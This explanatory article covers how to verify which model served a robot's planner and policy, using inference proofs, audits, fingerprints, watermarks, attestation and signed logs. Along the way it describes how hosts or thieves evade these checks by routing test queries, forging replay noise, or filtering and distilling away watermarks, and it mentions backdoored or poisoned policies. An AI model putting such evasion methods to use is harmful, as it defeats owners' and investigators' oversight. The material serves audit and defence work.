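*FlashProve-Next*, published in November 2026, combines random sampling with zero-knowledge proofs to check the floating-point model actually served. The provider publishes a commitment covering the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for picking tokens. While the model answers a request, a recorder saves the inputs and outputs of its operations. The provider then commits to this record before a random draw selects some of the operations and generated tokens. Finally, the provider proves that the selected operations stayed within their permitted rounding errors and that the selected tokens followed the rule.

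Each check starts from the recorded input to the operation being checked, so rounding errors from earlier operations do not add up. On five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix calculations failed. However, a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, put three quarters of the results of two types of operation outside the tolerance on a small Qwen model. Changing the settings to meet the tolerance reduced serving speed by 1% to 3%.

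The default guarantee is too weak for checking individual robot commands. It allows the provider to skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the generated tokens, in every answer. The guarantee may be enough to stop a provider from saving money with a cheaper model, but changing "left" to "right" in a subtask takes only one token. The provider can lower the limit to 10% by checking about 6.6 times as many samples. Hidden reasoning counts towards the total, so one changed word in a long answer could still be below the limit.

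The proof also doesn't identify the machine that did the work. It shows that the provider has a record of a sufficiently correct calculation, but the provider could have made that record after sending the answer.

### Fitting a check into a robot's schedule

The table gives the published times and proof sizes for one request. Anchuri and colleagues timed their own protocol and zkLLM, a full zero-knowledge system, on the same computer. They took zkLLM's proof size from its original paper.

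| Check | Who needs the weights | Extra work for the server | Work for the checker | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed replay (Karvonen and colleagues) | Checker | None | One run over the finished text | Seed only |
| TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues) | Checker | Small | One run over the finished text | 258 bytes per 32 tokens |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | Server | 388.3 s | 2.36 s | 183 kB |
| Random path, Llama-2-7B (Anchuri and colleagues) | Server | About 6 ms | 12.4 ms | 3.4 MB |
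| AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues) | Server and its TEE | Hashing at block edges | One block, recomputed in the TEE | Hashes |
| *FlashProve-Next*, Qwen3-0.6B | Server | 570 s | 10.8 s | 8 MiB |

The robot can't wait 388 seconds for proof of a one-second chunk of actions, or even of a ten-second subtask. *FlashProve-Next* took 570 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. The same paper reports a proof in 1.49 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model, but that test covered only one component and did not link the calculation to the answer the user received.

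Only the random-path protocol has published times short enough to check a plan before the robot acts. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, its 3.4 megabytes would take about 0.27 seconds to arrive, which would fit easily between the planner's subtasks. If a policy server sent the chunks, the check would take more than a quarter of each second, plus a round trip for the random number.

The other methods work better for checks after the robot has moved. They can identify a substituted model and support a claim against the host, but the safety controller still has to prevent the harm.

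### How many plans to audit

Checking every chunk may cost too much, so the owner can check a random share q of them. If k chunks came from a substituted model and the check always recognises one, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose the owner checks 1% of chunks. At one chunk a second, five minutes of substituted work is 300 chunks, and the chance of catching the substitution is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If checking a substituted chunk reveals the substitution only half the time, the chance falls to 78%. A single substituted chunk has at most a 1% chance of detection.

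Random audits are therefore good at catching a host that routinely uses a cheaper model, but poor at explaining a single accident. The harmful movement in the warehouse came from one or two chunks, which a 1% audit would probably have missed. But after an accident, the owner knows which chunks to examine. The contract should require the host to commit to each plan's record when it sends the plan, and to keep the data needed for a later check. If the host commits only to the plans it expects the owner to audit, it can cheat on the others.

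An eight-hour shift has 28,800 chunks, so a 1% audit examines 288. If the check wrongly rejects 1% of genuine chunks, the owner will get about three false alarms per shift. One failed check should lead to a closer look, and a run of failures would be much stronger evidence of a problem.

Proving only 1% of answers also makes the computation more manageable. A *FlashProve-Next* proof takes about 103 times as much computation as the answer, so proving at this rate roughly doubles the total. The warehouse planner sends 2,880 subtasks per shift. Proving 29 of them at 570 seconds each would take about 4.6 hours, and a planner with more than 0.6 billion parameters would probably need longer.

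### Action models that start from noise

Most of these methods were developed for language models. Seed replay should transfer most directly to VLA models that generate actions as tokens. The two-armed robot's 700-token chunk described earlier is more than twice as long as the 300 tokens Karvonen and colleagues needed to detect 4-bit rounding. One chunk might therefore be enough, although action tokens may be more predictable than words and so provide less evidence. If the model always picks the most probable token, the checker doesn't need a seed.

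Models such as π0 instead turn random noise into a list of movements, so the checker has to compare numbers directly. It can accept the list if every number is within a set tolerance of the checker's own result. Setting that tolerance would require measuring how much the results of correct runs differ between chips after π0's ten refinement steps.

The checker also needs the starting noise, and it matters who chose it. The noise has as many numbers as the chunk, and a program can run the refinement approximately backwards. In principle, an attacker could start with a harmful chunk, find noise that produces something close to it, and record that noise as if it were random. The genuine policy would then reproduce the harmful chunk on replay.

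To prevent this, the owner can choose a seed s in advance and require the noise for chunk i to be

r_i = G(s, i)

where G is an agreed random-number generator. Each chunk then has only one permitted noise. The robot should also save the exact camera images and joint positions that the policy received, because even compressed copies of the images could change the result.

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these proofs or replay checks on a VLA model. Researchers have tested watermarks on π0.5, for example in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026), but a watermark doesn't show that the model calculated an action chunk correctly. Xu, Jin and colleagues' exact replays of π0.5 come closer to such a test, but they were studying rounding and didn't try to pass off a substituted model. Because the weights of π0.5 are public, another team could repeat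 the replays on different chips and with altered weights. That would show whether the differences between chips are small enough for an owner to recognise a substituted policy.

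## Identifying a model from its outputs and motions

Replay requires the model's weights, and proofs require the host's cooperation. A warehouse owner who has neither can still send the planner ordinary requests and study the answers. A fingerprint is a pattern already present in a model's outputs that helps identify the model. A watermark is a pattern that the model's owner adds to make the model or its outputs recognisable later. Customers mostly use fingerprints to check a service, while companies use watermarks to recognise their own model in someone else's robot.

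### Comparing a service with a reference

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a statistical test for this. The checker sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, with the same sampling settings. For any two answers to the same prompt, the checker counts the positions where both have the same token. The test then computes

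D = k(reference, reference) + k(service, service) − 2 · k(reference, service)

where each k is the average count over many pairs of answers. If both sets come from the same model, the service's answers resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble each other, so D is close to zero. To find out how large a D chance alone could produce, the checker can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute it.

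The simulations used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a typical alteration, such as rounded weights, 77.4% of the time. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models.

In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). Eleven did not match Meta's released weights, whereas a 5% false-alarm rate would produce only one or two mismatches by chance. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights more than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

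The test doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch, which could be deliberate rounding or a mistake in the serving software. The figure is more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to providers today. *AgentProv* (2026) repeats the figure and describes the 11 endpoints as having "silently drifted", but a mismatch with Meta's weights doesn't show that a service changed over time.

For a closed planner, the owner has no weights to use as a reference, but can compare new answers with the service's earlier ones. The warehouse could save a few hundred answers during acceptance testing and repeat the prompts every month. A clear difference would show that something had changed, even if the model's name stayed the same. If the warehouse buys access through a reseller, it can compare the reseller's answers with those of the official service, as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026)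 does.

### Random numbers as fingerprints

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked each model 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The full study, published in July, tested 165 models on ten such tasks in four languages and cost $34.44.

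Bruckner measures the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. The test accepts an endpoint as genuine if its distance from a trusted reference is below a threshold. With all 40 combinations of task and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the equal error rate was 10.6%.

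These error rates are low enough for screening but too high to justify an accusation. Suppose 10 endpoints in 100 serve a substitute. At an error rate of 7.3%, the test would flag about nine of them and about seven of the other 90, so more than 40% of the flagged endpoints would be false positives.

The study also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model, about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. But further training can hide a relationship. An Nvidia model derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

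*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, another audit from July 2026, which needs fewer queries. IRIS requests short random strings, such as eight digits, and turns each reply into 179 measurements, including how often each digit appears and how long repeated runs are. A classifier trained on replies from known models then estimates the probability that the promised model wrote the reply, and IRIS averages the evidence over several replies.

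On 17 commercial models, IRIS reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.99 with eight queries. AUC here is the probability that a substitute's replies look more suspicious than the genuine model's, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 32 queries, IRIS named the right model 98% of the time.

### Services that substitute only some requests

A provider may send only some requests to a cheaper model, and only the replies to those requests contain evidence of the substitute. Zhang and colleagues could typically separate honest services from mixed ones (an AUC of 0.95) with about 64 queries when the cheaper model handled 5% of requests, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%, so halving the share doubled the number of queries needed.

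A stricter version of the audit used 80 queries and a threshold fixed in advance. When a provider diverted 30% of requests, the audit detected it 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms. Those figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because the two models were closely related, such as two versions of Qwen3. A host that replaces a planner with a smaller model from the same family might therefore escape detection.

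IRIS can also estimate the diverted share:

ε = (f − a) / (q − a)

Here f is the share of the service's replies that look unusual for the promised model, a is the share that would look unusual if they all came from that model, and q is the share that would look unusual if they all came from the substitute. If a is 2%, q is 62% and f is 20%, then ε, the estimated share of replies from the substitute, is (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02), or 30%. In tests with known substitutes, the estimates were within about four percentage points of the true share. An estimate like this could support a contract claim by showing roughly how much of the promised service was missing.

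Both July studies also compared providers that offered the same model. IRIS could tell the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs, while Bruckner found that 10 of 34 pairs diverged. The figures differ partly because IRIS counted any detectable difference, and Bruckner only those about as large as the differences between separate models. Rounding a model's weights can cause either kind of difference. Whether rounding breaches a contract depends on which test of sameness the contract uses.

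Unofficial resellers appear to be worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, reports that about 45.8% of these resellers' endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and that one sold as GPT-5 looked like the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

### Why fingerprints can mislead

A dishonest host could recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner argues that auditors can reword simple questions endlessly and mix them with normal traffic, but leaves testing the rewording to later work. Mixing them in is harder for a robot, because the warehouse planner normally receives pictures of shelves and a list of jobs, and a request for a random number would stand out. *AgentProv* instead examines which tools a model chooses, which is closer to what a planner does when it calls a robot's functions.

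Conversation history can also disguise a model. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model can inherit another model's identity signals from its text, and warns that a reseller could exploit this by starting with the promised model, then switching to a substitute and keeping the earlier text in the history. A robot planner often receives notes from its earlier steps, so a substitute that took over mid-shift might look like the model that wrote them.

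Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering because the reasoning changes how they choose the final word. A planner that works this way would need its own reference data and error rates.

### From words to movements

An AI agent's actions can also identify the model it runs, at least when the agent operates web pages. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a classifier given only the agents' actions and timing picked the right model about ten times as often as chance. When the researchers delayed the actions by five seconds and retrained the classifier, it relied less on timing and more on features such as where the agent clicked. The classifier was much worse at detecting that an agent ran a model absent from its training data, with an AUC only a little above 0.60 in many cases.

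A robot arm's motions seem to reveal less about the model behind them, because two policies that have learned the same task well tend to move the arm in nearly the same way. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* tested an ordinary fingerprinting method on VLA models. The protected model scored 1.000 for similarity to itself, and a separately trained model without the watermark scored 0.998. Such a small gap is a poor basis for an accusation of copying, so robot researchers have turned to watermarks.

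### GuardVLA's secret trigger

The same paper introduces GuardVLA (May 2026), which hides a watermark in the model's weights. Before releasing the model, the owner fine-tunes it on demonstrations whose camera images contain a faint pattern encoding a secret message. For π0.5, the owner slightly warps the images instead. The owner also trains two comparison models, one on clean images and one on images that encode other random messages.

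The owner then trains two parts together to distinguish the watermarked model from the two comparison models. These parts are used only for checking. One replaces the projector, which passes visual information to the language model. The other is a classifier that replaces the part that produces actions. To check a suspect model, an auditor fits both parts into it and shows it ordinary images. Instead of actions, the model then outputs a probability that it contains the watermark. BadVLA's backdoor, by contrast, makes the robot fail when the trigger appears.

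The watermarked π0.5 received an average probability of 99.85%, compared with 0.03% and 0.01% for the comparison models. On the longest group of simulated tasks, it succeeded 94.2% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the clean model. Watermarking OpenVLA-OFT lowered its success rate on those tasks from 94.4% to 91.8%, so the effect on performance is small and can be positive or negative.

The watermark survived further training on different tasks and rounding the weights to 4 bits, although the rounding cut the robot's success rate from 96.8% to 86.4%. The team reports that it also survived distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the original's outputs. But this student started from the watermarked weights and trained for only 400 steps, so the result is weak evidence that the watermark would survive in a student trained from scratch.

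A high probability can still be wrong. An early version of the classifier, without the replacement projector, gave 98% to an official model that had no watermark, while the final version gave that model 0.01%. A court should therefore ask for the check to be run on many unrelated models as well as on the suspect model. The court may also have to order the check, because the auditor must insert parts into the suspect model and its operator can refuse.

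### Coloured noise that a camera can read

CoNoCo (December 2025) needs no access to the robot. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, designed it for policies that choose each action as an average plus random noise:

a = μ + Σ · w

Here μ is the policy's mean action, w is the noise and Σ sets the noise's size. Normally, the noise at each step is independent of the noise at the previous step. CoNoCo instead uses a secret seed to generate coloured noise, which is concentrated in a secret range of frequencies. Each individual action has the same probabilities as before, but over time the robot's motion contains a faint, repeatable rhythm.

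To look for the watermark, the auditor measures the robot's speed from a recording and regenerates the noise from the seed. For each frequency in the secret range, the detector computes the coherency:

C = |S_wv| / √(S_ww · S_vv)

S_ww and S_vv are the strengths of the noise and of the measured speed at that frequency, and S_wv measures how consistently the two vary together. C runs from 0 to 1. A heavy robot weakens and delays the rhythm, but if it always does so in the same linear way, C doesn't change. This is why a camera can pick up a signal that began as a motor command. The detector also tries many control rates, since the auditor may not know how often the policy ran.

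The team tested a small wheeled robot driving to random points. Each run lasted 50 seconds, or about 1,000 actions, and a motion-capture system recorded it. The method was among the best of those compared at detection, and a detector with the wrong seed did not find the watermark. The near-perfect video results came from simulated robots filmed by a stationary camera with a clear view. In a real warehouse, shelves and people would often block the view.

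Researchers disagree about how easily a thief could filter out the rhythm. Amir and colleagues simulated a policy with 60% of its normal motion in the secret frequency range, and a strong filter distorted its actions by 37.5%. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* tested a simpler watermark, a sine wave added to π0.5's actions. A filter cut detection from 82% of runs to 17% while changing the actions only modestly. Filtering distorts useful motion more when more of that motion shares the watermark's frequencies. Amir and colleagues advise choosing a range that the policy uses little, but this may also make the watermark easier to remove without much distortion.

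### A keyed noise seed

*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (June 2026) avoids this problem by marking the noise before the model turns it into actions. It suits models that start from noise, such as π0.5. For selected chunks, the owner replaces the usual noise z with

z' = √(1 − β²) · z + β · r

where r is a second set of random numbers, generated from a secret key, the episode's public identifier and the chunk's position. An episode is one attempt at a task. The strength β lies between 0 and 1. Because z and r are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of z' is (1 − β²) + β² = 1. The model therefore receives noise with its usual distribution, and someone without the key can't recognise a marked draw.

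The main tests used β = 1, which made z' equal to r, so the key determined all the noise in the marked chunks. Unlike the agreed seed that prevents forged replays, the watermark's key is secret and affects the noise in at most five chunks per episode.

The auditor sees only what the robot did. With π0.5 on a single arm, the model produces 32 numbers per action and the arm uses seven of them. The auditor therefore searches for noise that would explain those seven, by minimising

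‖F(z, o) − y‖² / (2σ²) + λ‖z‖² / 2

Here F is the owner's model restricted to the numbers the robot uses, o is the observation, and y is the recorded action chunk. The first term measures how badly the model's output fits the recording, and the second penalises improbable noise. The constants σ and λ set the balance between them. The search starts from several random guesses and keeps the best result.

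If the owner's key produced the noise, the recovered z should correlate with r. The auditor multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and repeats the calculation for 32 decoy keys. The episode's score is the number of standard deviations by which the real key's sum exceeds the decoys' average. Adding the scores from several episodes makes a weak signal easier to detect.

The researchers tested π0.5 and LingBot-VA, a model that predicts a future scene before choosing actions, on two sets of simulated tasks, one one-armed and one two-armed. With 16 episodes and the threshold set for 1% false alarms, they detected every marked run in all four combinations of model and task set, but in one combination the false-alarm rate on unmarked runs was 2.4%. An owner should therefore set the threshold using unmarked runs as well as decoy keys.

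### How many episodes a check needs

An owner can estimate the number of episodes from the accuracy on a single one. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long one-armed tasks, the single-episode AUC was 0.901. Suppose that the scores of marked and unmarked episodes follow bell curves of equal width. The separation d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) = 1.414 × 1.287 ≈ 1.82

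Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Adding n independent episodes multiplies the distance between the averages by n, but the spread by only √n, so the separation grows as √n. To find 99% of marked runs at 1% false alarms, the auditor needs

n ≥ ((Φ⁻¹(0.99) + Φ⁻¹(0.99)) / d′)² = ((2.326 + 2.326) / 1.82)² ≈ 6.5

or seven episodes. The same calculation gives the other estimates in this table, where the last column shows what the researchers measured. RoboTwin is the two-armed set of tasks.

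| π0.5 recordings | AUC, one episode | d′ | Episodes needed | Marked runs found with 16 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, unaltered | 0.901 | 1.82 | 7 | 100% |
| RoboTwin, unaltered | 0.852 | 1.48 | 10 | 100% |
| LIBERO-10, default smoothing | 0.70 | 0.74 | 40 | 69% |
| LIBERO-10, strongest jitter | 0.56 | 0.21 | roughly 500 | 5% |
| LIBERO-10, strongest smoothing | 0.54 | 0.14 | roughly 1,000 | 2% |

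Smoothing averages each action with earlier ones, and jitter adds random noise. The strongest settings left the robot's success rate near 95%, so a thief could use them without ruining the stolen policy. Even with 64 episodes, the auditor found fewer than 20% of the watermarked runs. The attacks worked only on π0.5 with one arm, where the auditor sees few of the model's numbers, and LingBot-VA's watermark survived all of them.

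Training a student model on the actions of a watermarked model removes the watermark. When these students ran with ordinary noise, detection fell to an AUC of 0.504 for π0.5 and 0.508 for LingBot-VA, which is no better than guessing. The students had learned the task, but their noise no longer came from the key. Students did inherit a cruder watermark that repeated a small set of patterns, with a detection AUC of 0.74 to 0.87, but such a watermark is easier to discover and allows fewer separate keys.

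An owner can trace a leak by giving each customer a different key, so the number of possible keys matters. With 33 possible keys for π0.5 on LIBERO-10, identification was correct every time from 16 episodes, but only 44% of the time from one.

An owner could also cheat by searching for a key that happens to fit a rival's robot. If the threshold lets one wrong key in 1,000 pass, about 1,000 guesses would be enough. The owner should therefore publish a hash of the key before the dispute begins, so that nobody can choose it afterwards. Even then, the researchers warn against relying too heavily on their method in legal settings.

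### Evidence about one harmful movement

If the warehouse policy had a keyed watermark, the one or two chunks that produced the harmful movement might not be marked. For a single marked chunk from π0.5, the researchers measured an AUC of 0.775, which gives a d′ of about 1.07. At a 1% false alarm rate, the auditor would recognise such a chunk only about one time in ten. CoNoCo's tests used about 1,000 actions, which the warehouse arm takes 20 seconds to perform, while the harmful movement lasted 0.2 seconds.

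Like random audits, black-box tests of the planner don't identify which model produced a particular output. IRIS, for example, might show that the host diverted 30% of requests to another model, but not which model wrote the subtask before an accident.

GuardVLA's watermark remains after fine-tuning and 4-bit rounding, so an investigator can use it to link a stolen model to its source, but not to determine whether the original, fine-tuned or rounded version was running. With the keyed seed, a supplier could assign a new key to each release. The investigator would still need several episodes to read the watermark, and if an intruder stole the whole system, the intruder's robot would also produce the right watermark.

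Amir and colleagues propose the CoNoCo watermark for accident investigations, because a crash can destroy a robot's logs and someone facing blame can alter them. Footage from a third party's camera is harder to tamper with. If such a camera had filmed the warehouse arm for several minutes, and the policy had this watermark, the footage might show whose policy had been controlling the arm. It would not show whether the last fifth of a second of motion came from that policy or from an intruder who had just taken over the motors.

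## Linking the plan to what the robot did

To prove that the arm moved because of a harmful chunk, the warehouse owner needs both proof that the policy computed the chunk and evidence from the robot itself, recorded as it moved.

### How a plan changes before it reaches the motors

Gong and colleagues describe the last two steps between a policy and a movement as functions:

command = control(action, state)

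new state = hardware(state, command)

The state includes the arm's position. The same action produces different motor commands when the arm starts from different positions, and the same command produces a different movement when the gripper holds a heavy box.

Ordinary software can change the plan before the robot carries it out. Many robots smooth their movements, for example by averaging each new target with the last command. If the policy outputs 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the joint is already at 10, the robot sends 10, 15 and 22.5, so two of the three commands match nothing the policy produced. A robot that computes its next chunk of actions while moving drops the rest of the old chunk when the new one arrives. If a chunk arrives late, the object the robot is handling may have moved. The safety controller can also stop the arm, and an operator can take over the controls. Someone who has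 altered the motor-control program can move the arm regardless of the policy's output.

In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando recommends treating a model's output as a proposal. Each proposal would have an expiry time, such as 500 milliseconds, and an identifier linking it to the model version and the log. Other software could approve, change or reject the proposal, and the robot would always be able to stop. The log would then have to record both the proposal and what happened to it.

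### Checking the code that moves the joints

The joint controller is a small conventional program, so it is much easier to attest than a policy with billions of weights. But hashing it at start-up is not enough, because an attacker can make unaltered code run in the wrong order. For example, an attacker could exploit a memory error in a delivery drone's program to jump to the function that releases the package, dropping it in mid-flight without changing the program's code.

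*C-FLAT* (2016) computes a fingerprint of the exact path a program takes, which a remote checker can compare with the permitted paths. Its test program controlled a syringe pump. A drone is harder to check this way because the autopilot ArduCopter makes more than 3.1 million jumps a second between parts of its code. In *ARI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that recording every jump with existing methods added 522% to the running time, enough to stop the drone from flying.

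The ARI system works like an aircraft's flight recorder. The developer divides the program into compartments and marks the critical ones, and the compiler adds checks that stop each compartment from accessing the others' memory. Inside a critical compartment, ARI records which way the program went at each branch. Elsewhere it records only moves between compartments and when they happened. A trusted program signs the log. After the flight, a checker retraces the recorded path through a copy of the program and looks for forbidden jumps, abnormal values and unusual timing.

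When the controller that keeps the drone level was marked as critical, ARI increased the average running time by 10.7% or 17.2%, depending on how the team divided the program. On a real quadcopter with the slower division, each of the 22 tasks stayed within its time limit on average. But a task that meets its limit on average can still sometimes run late, and the team did a formal worst-case analysis only for two simpler devices, a syringe pump and an oxygen concentrator.

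A late correction can destabilise a machine, and the warehouse arm's joint controller has one millisecond for each correction. If the calculation takes 0.5 milliseconds, an extra 10.7% brings it to 0.55 milliseconds, which fits, but an extra 522% brings it to 3.1 milliseconds, which misses the deadline.

The proofs of execution described earlier conflict with deadlines in another way. To guarantee that nothing interfered, the device suspends all other programs until the function finishes. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, present a system, PEARTS, that allows interruptions and records them. Before another program runs, PEARTS closes off the function's memory. If the other program tries to use that memory anyway, PEARTS notes the attempt and lets it continue, since blocking it might delay something urgent. The final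 report has the form

σ = Sign(k, [h(F), n, interference log, timing log, output])

where F is the function's code, k is the device's secret key and n is the checker's nonce. The checker decides whether any interruption was long enough or intrusive enough to matter.

Eight test programs ran 10.6% to 19.8% longer with PEARTS, and its reports were 84 to 244 bytes long. The prototype ran on a 110-megahertz microcontroller, so the method suits a joint controller but not a VLA policy. Like a recorded TLS session, the reports rely on a shared key, so reports meant as evidence in court would need digital signatures instead.

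In *ARTO*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) have the vehicle make quick partial checks as it runs and a remote computer do the complete check. They report that the overhead on robotic vehicle autopilots stayed within real-time limits.

### Evidence that is too old

Attestation can also fail a moving machine because the evidence is out of date. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic signal for right of way. The roadside computer must decide before the vehicle arrives, and it needs recent evidence that nobody has tampered with its own software. Nikou and colleagues calculate two margins:

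response margin = D − (t_d − t_r)

freshness margin = F − (t_d − t_a)

D is the time until the vehicle arrives, and F is the maximum age of acceptable evidence. The other values are the times of the request (t_r), the decision (t_d) and the evidence (t_a). The computer may agree only if its software passed the check and neither margin is negative.

Suppose a warehouse robot is five metres from an automatic door and moving at one metre a second, so D, the time until it reaches the door, is five seconds. The door's evidence is four seconds old when the robot requests entry, and the decision takes two seconds. That leaves a response margin of three seconds. But the evidence will be six seconds old by the time the decision is made, so if F, its maximum allowed age, is also five seconds, the freshness margin is minus one second and the door must stay shut.

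The team combined simulated traffic with timings from a real microcontroller and TPM. The evidence was usable in three quarters of the situations they considered and too old in the rest, so attesting more often would help more than faster hardware. They had set F equal to D, so any late decision also rests on stale evidence, and the system reports staleness first. An owner who wants to tell a slow network from old evidence should log both margins.

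### Signed records in a hash chain

A log file on the robot is weak evidence if anyone with access can edit it. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before:

H_i = h(R_i ‖ H_{i−1})

R_i is the content of record i and H_i is its hash. Changing one record changes every later hash. *Traceable World State* (2026), which applies this method to a robot's record of its surroundings, points out that a chain alone does not show who wrote it. Someone who controls the robot can also replace the entire log with a new, consistent one. To prevent this, the robot has to sign its records and regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company.

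In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a way to link plans to actions for groups of robots and the models that direct them. The sender signs each message and lists the hashes of the earlier messages it acted on. At regular intervals, a recorder seals all new messages under a single hash, and the manufacturer, model provider, factory operator, insurer and regulator each keep a copy. In simulated accidents, forged messages framed an innocent party in all 450 trials with an unsigned log but had no effect with the signed log.

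Sealing protects only what the recorder has already sealed. If the warehouse robot sends out a hash once a minute, an intruder may still be able to delete the last minute of records, which matters most after an accident.

Signing also doesn't solve the earlier problem that a key holder can name the wrong model. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes the same limit in a system where an AI agent may act only after outside services sign statements, for example that a software build has passed its tests. The system can check who signed the statement but not whether the build passed.

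### One record from the warehouse robot

The policy produces a chunk every second, so the robot can write one record per chunk. The one below covers the harmful movement, with shortened hashes and invented values:

```json
{
  "record": 21608,
  "time": "14:00:07.000",
  "observation_hash": "91c4...7d20",
  "instruction": "Put the blue box on shelf 4",
  "planner_record": "c91f...08be",
  "configuration": "7be0...41d2",
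  "noise": "shift seed, chunk 21608",
  "output_hash": "3fa8...e615",
  "nonce": "58d1...a3c7",
  "attestation": "0b6e...92f4",
  "commands_hash": "d27a...5c19",
  "positions_hash": "64e3...b80a",
  "override": "safety stop after action 30",
  "previous_record": "af05...1e7b",
  "signature": "e8b2...60d9"
}
```

The planner record is the signed answer from the planner's host, so the entry ties the subtask to the chunk. The configuration hash covers the policy's weights, adapter and settings. The owner's server sent the nonce shortly before, so nobody could have prepared the record in advance. The attestation field points to the report on what the robot loaded. The commands hash covers the 600 motor commands that the joint controller sent during the first 30 actions, and the positions hash covers where the joints actually went.

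The images, actions, commands and joint positions themselves stay in separate files. An investigator hashes these files to confirm that they match the record, reruns the policy with the same noise, and compares the action chunk with the commands and the measured movement. The robot can complete the record only after the movement, so it should save the output hash beforehand, in case an accident cuts the power.

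### Three explanations for the same movement

Suppose the warehouse has all these records. Its planner runs in an attested virtual machine, the robot measures the policy when loading it, the joint controller produces proofs of execution, and an insurer holds recent hashes of the log. The arm makes its harmful movement at 2 p.m. The table shows which claims would hold in three versions of the incident. The first results column covers the planner's subtask, and the other two cover the policy's chunk.

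| Claim | Substituted cloud planner | Poisoned but genuine policy | False camera feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Holds for the host | Holds | Holds |
| Release | No evidence | Holds | Holds |
| Loading | No evidence for the model that answered | Holds | Holds |
| Computation | No proof from the promised planner | Holds | Holds for the false picture |
| Execution | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Still unknown | Which model answered | Who poisoned the policy, and how | Who changed the picture, and how |

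In the first version, the host sent the request to a cheaper model outside the attested machine. The subtask has the host's ordinary signature but not one from the key inside the TEE. A robot that checked for the TEE key's signature before moving would have refused the subtask, but this one only logged it.

The owner can now show that the host failed to prove which model it used. An auditor with access to the promised planner can run it on the recorded request to find out whether the switch caused the harm. If the planner writes the same subtask, the host broke the contract, but the switch probably made no difference to the accident. Du and Chen's audit also keeps these two findings separate. If the host had extracted the attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack, the records would look correct, and only the rerun might expose the substitution.

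A poisoned policy passes every check. The file is the one the supplier released, and rerunning it on the saved images produces the same harmful chunk. The rerun matters because the weights could have changed after the morning's measurement. An exact match makes such a change unlikely if the owner fixed the noise in advance.

The saved images may also reveal the trigger. If they show a red mug on a shelf, for example, the owner can edit it out and run the policy again. A safe result would suggest that the mug set off the movement, though the policy might have learned that response by accident. An investigator would need evidence from the supplier's training process to establish that somebody planted it.

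The false camera feed passes every check too, and the rerun again reproduces the harmful chunk. A conflict with other sensors exposes the false feed. For example, the policy's camera might show an empty shelf where a wall camera shows a worker's hand. If the policy produces a safe chunk from a corrected picture, the false picture probably caused the harmful one. Wang and colleagues say ARI can help to reveal a sensor attack but cannot confirm one.

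A camera that signed its own frames would expose a device inserted in the cable, but not a photograph held in front of the lens. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) labels every value with where it entered the robot, such as the operator, the camera or stored memory. In their design, text that the camera reads from a sign can't change a delivery address that the operator signed. Chepuri and Srivastava note that a label doesn't show whether a value is correct.

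The owner shouldn't leave the verdict to a language model. Du and Chen found that language-model judges blamed someone for every simulated accident that was nobody's fault, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

### How close existing systems come

No published robot system appears to join all these links, though a company may have built one privately. In a survey covering 61 defences up to August 2026, Liu and colleagues list provenance tracking and the conflict between real-time control and thorough checking among the field's open problems.

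Audita comes closest to the full log, but Du and Chen tested it only on language-model programs and simulated robots. It also assumes that nobody steals a signing key and that all influence passes through the recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside those messages, the audit failed to assign some of the responsibility, though it never assigned anyone too much. Real robots often influence one another without sending messages, for instance when one leaves a box in another's path.

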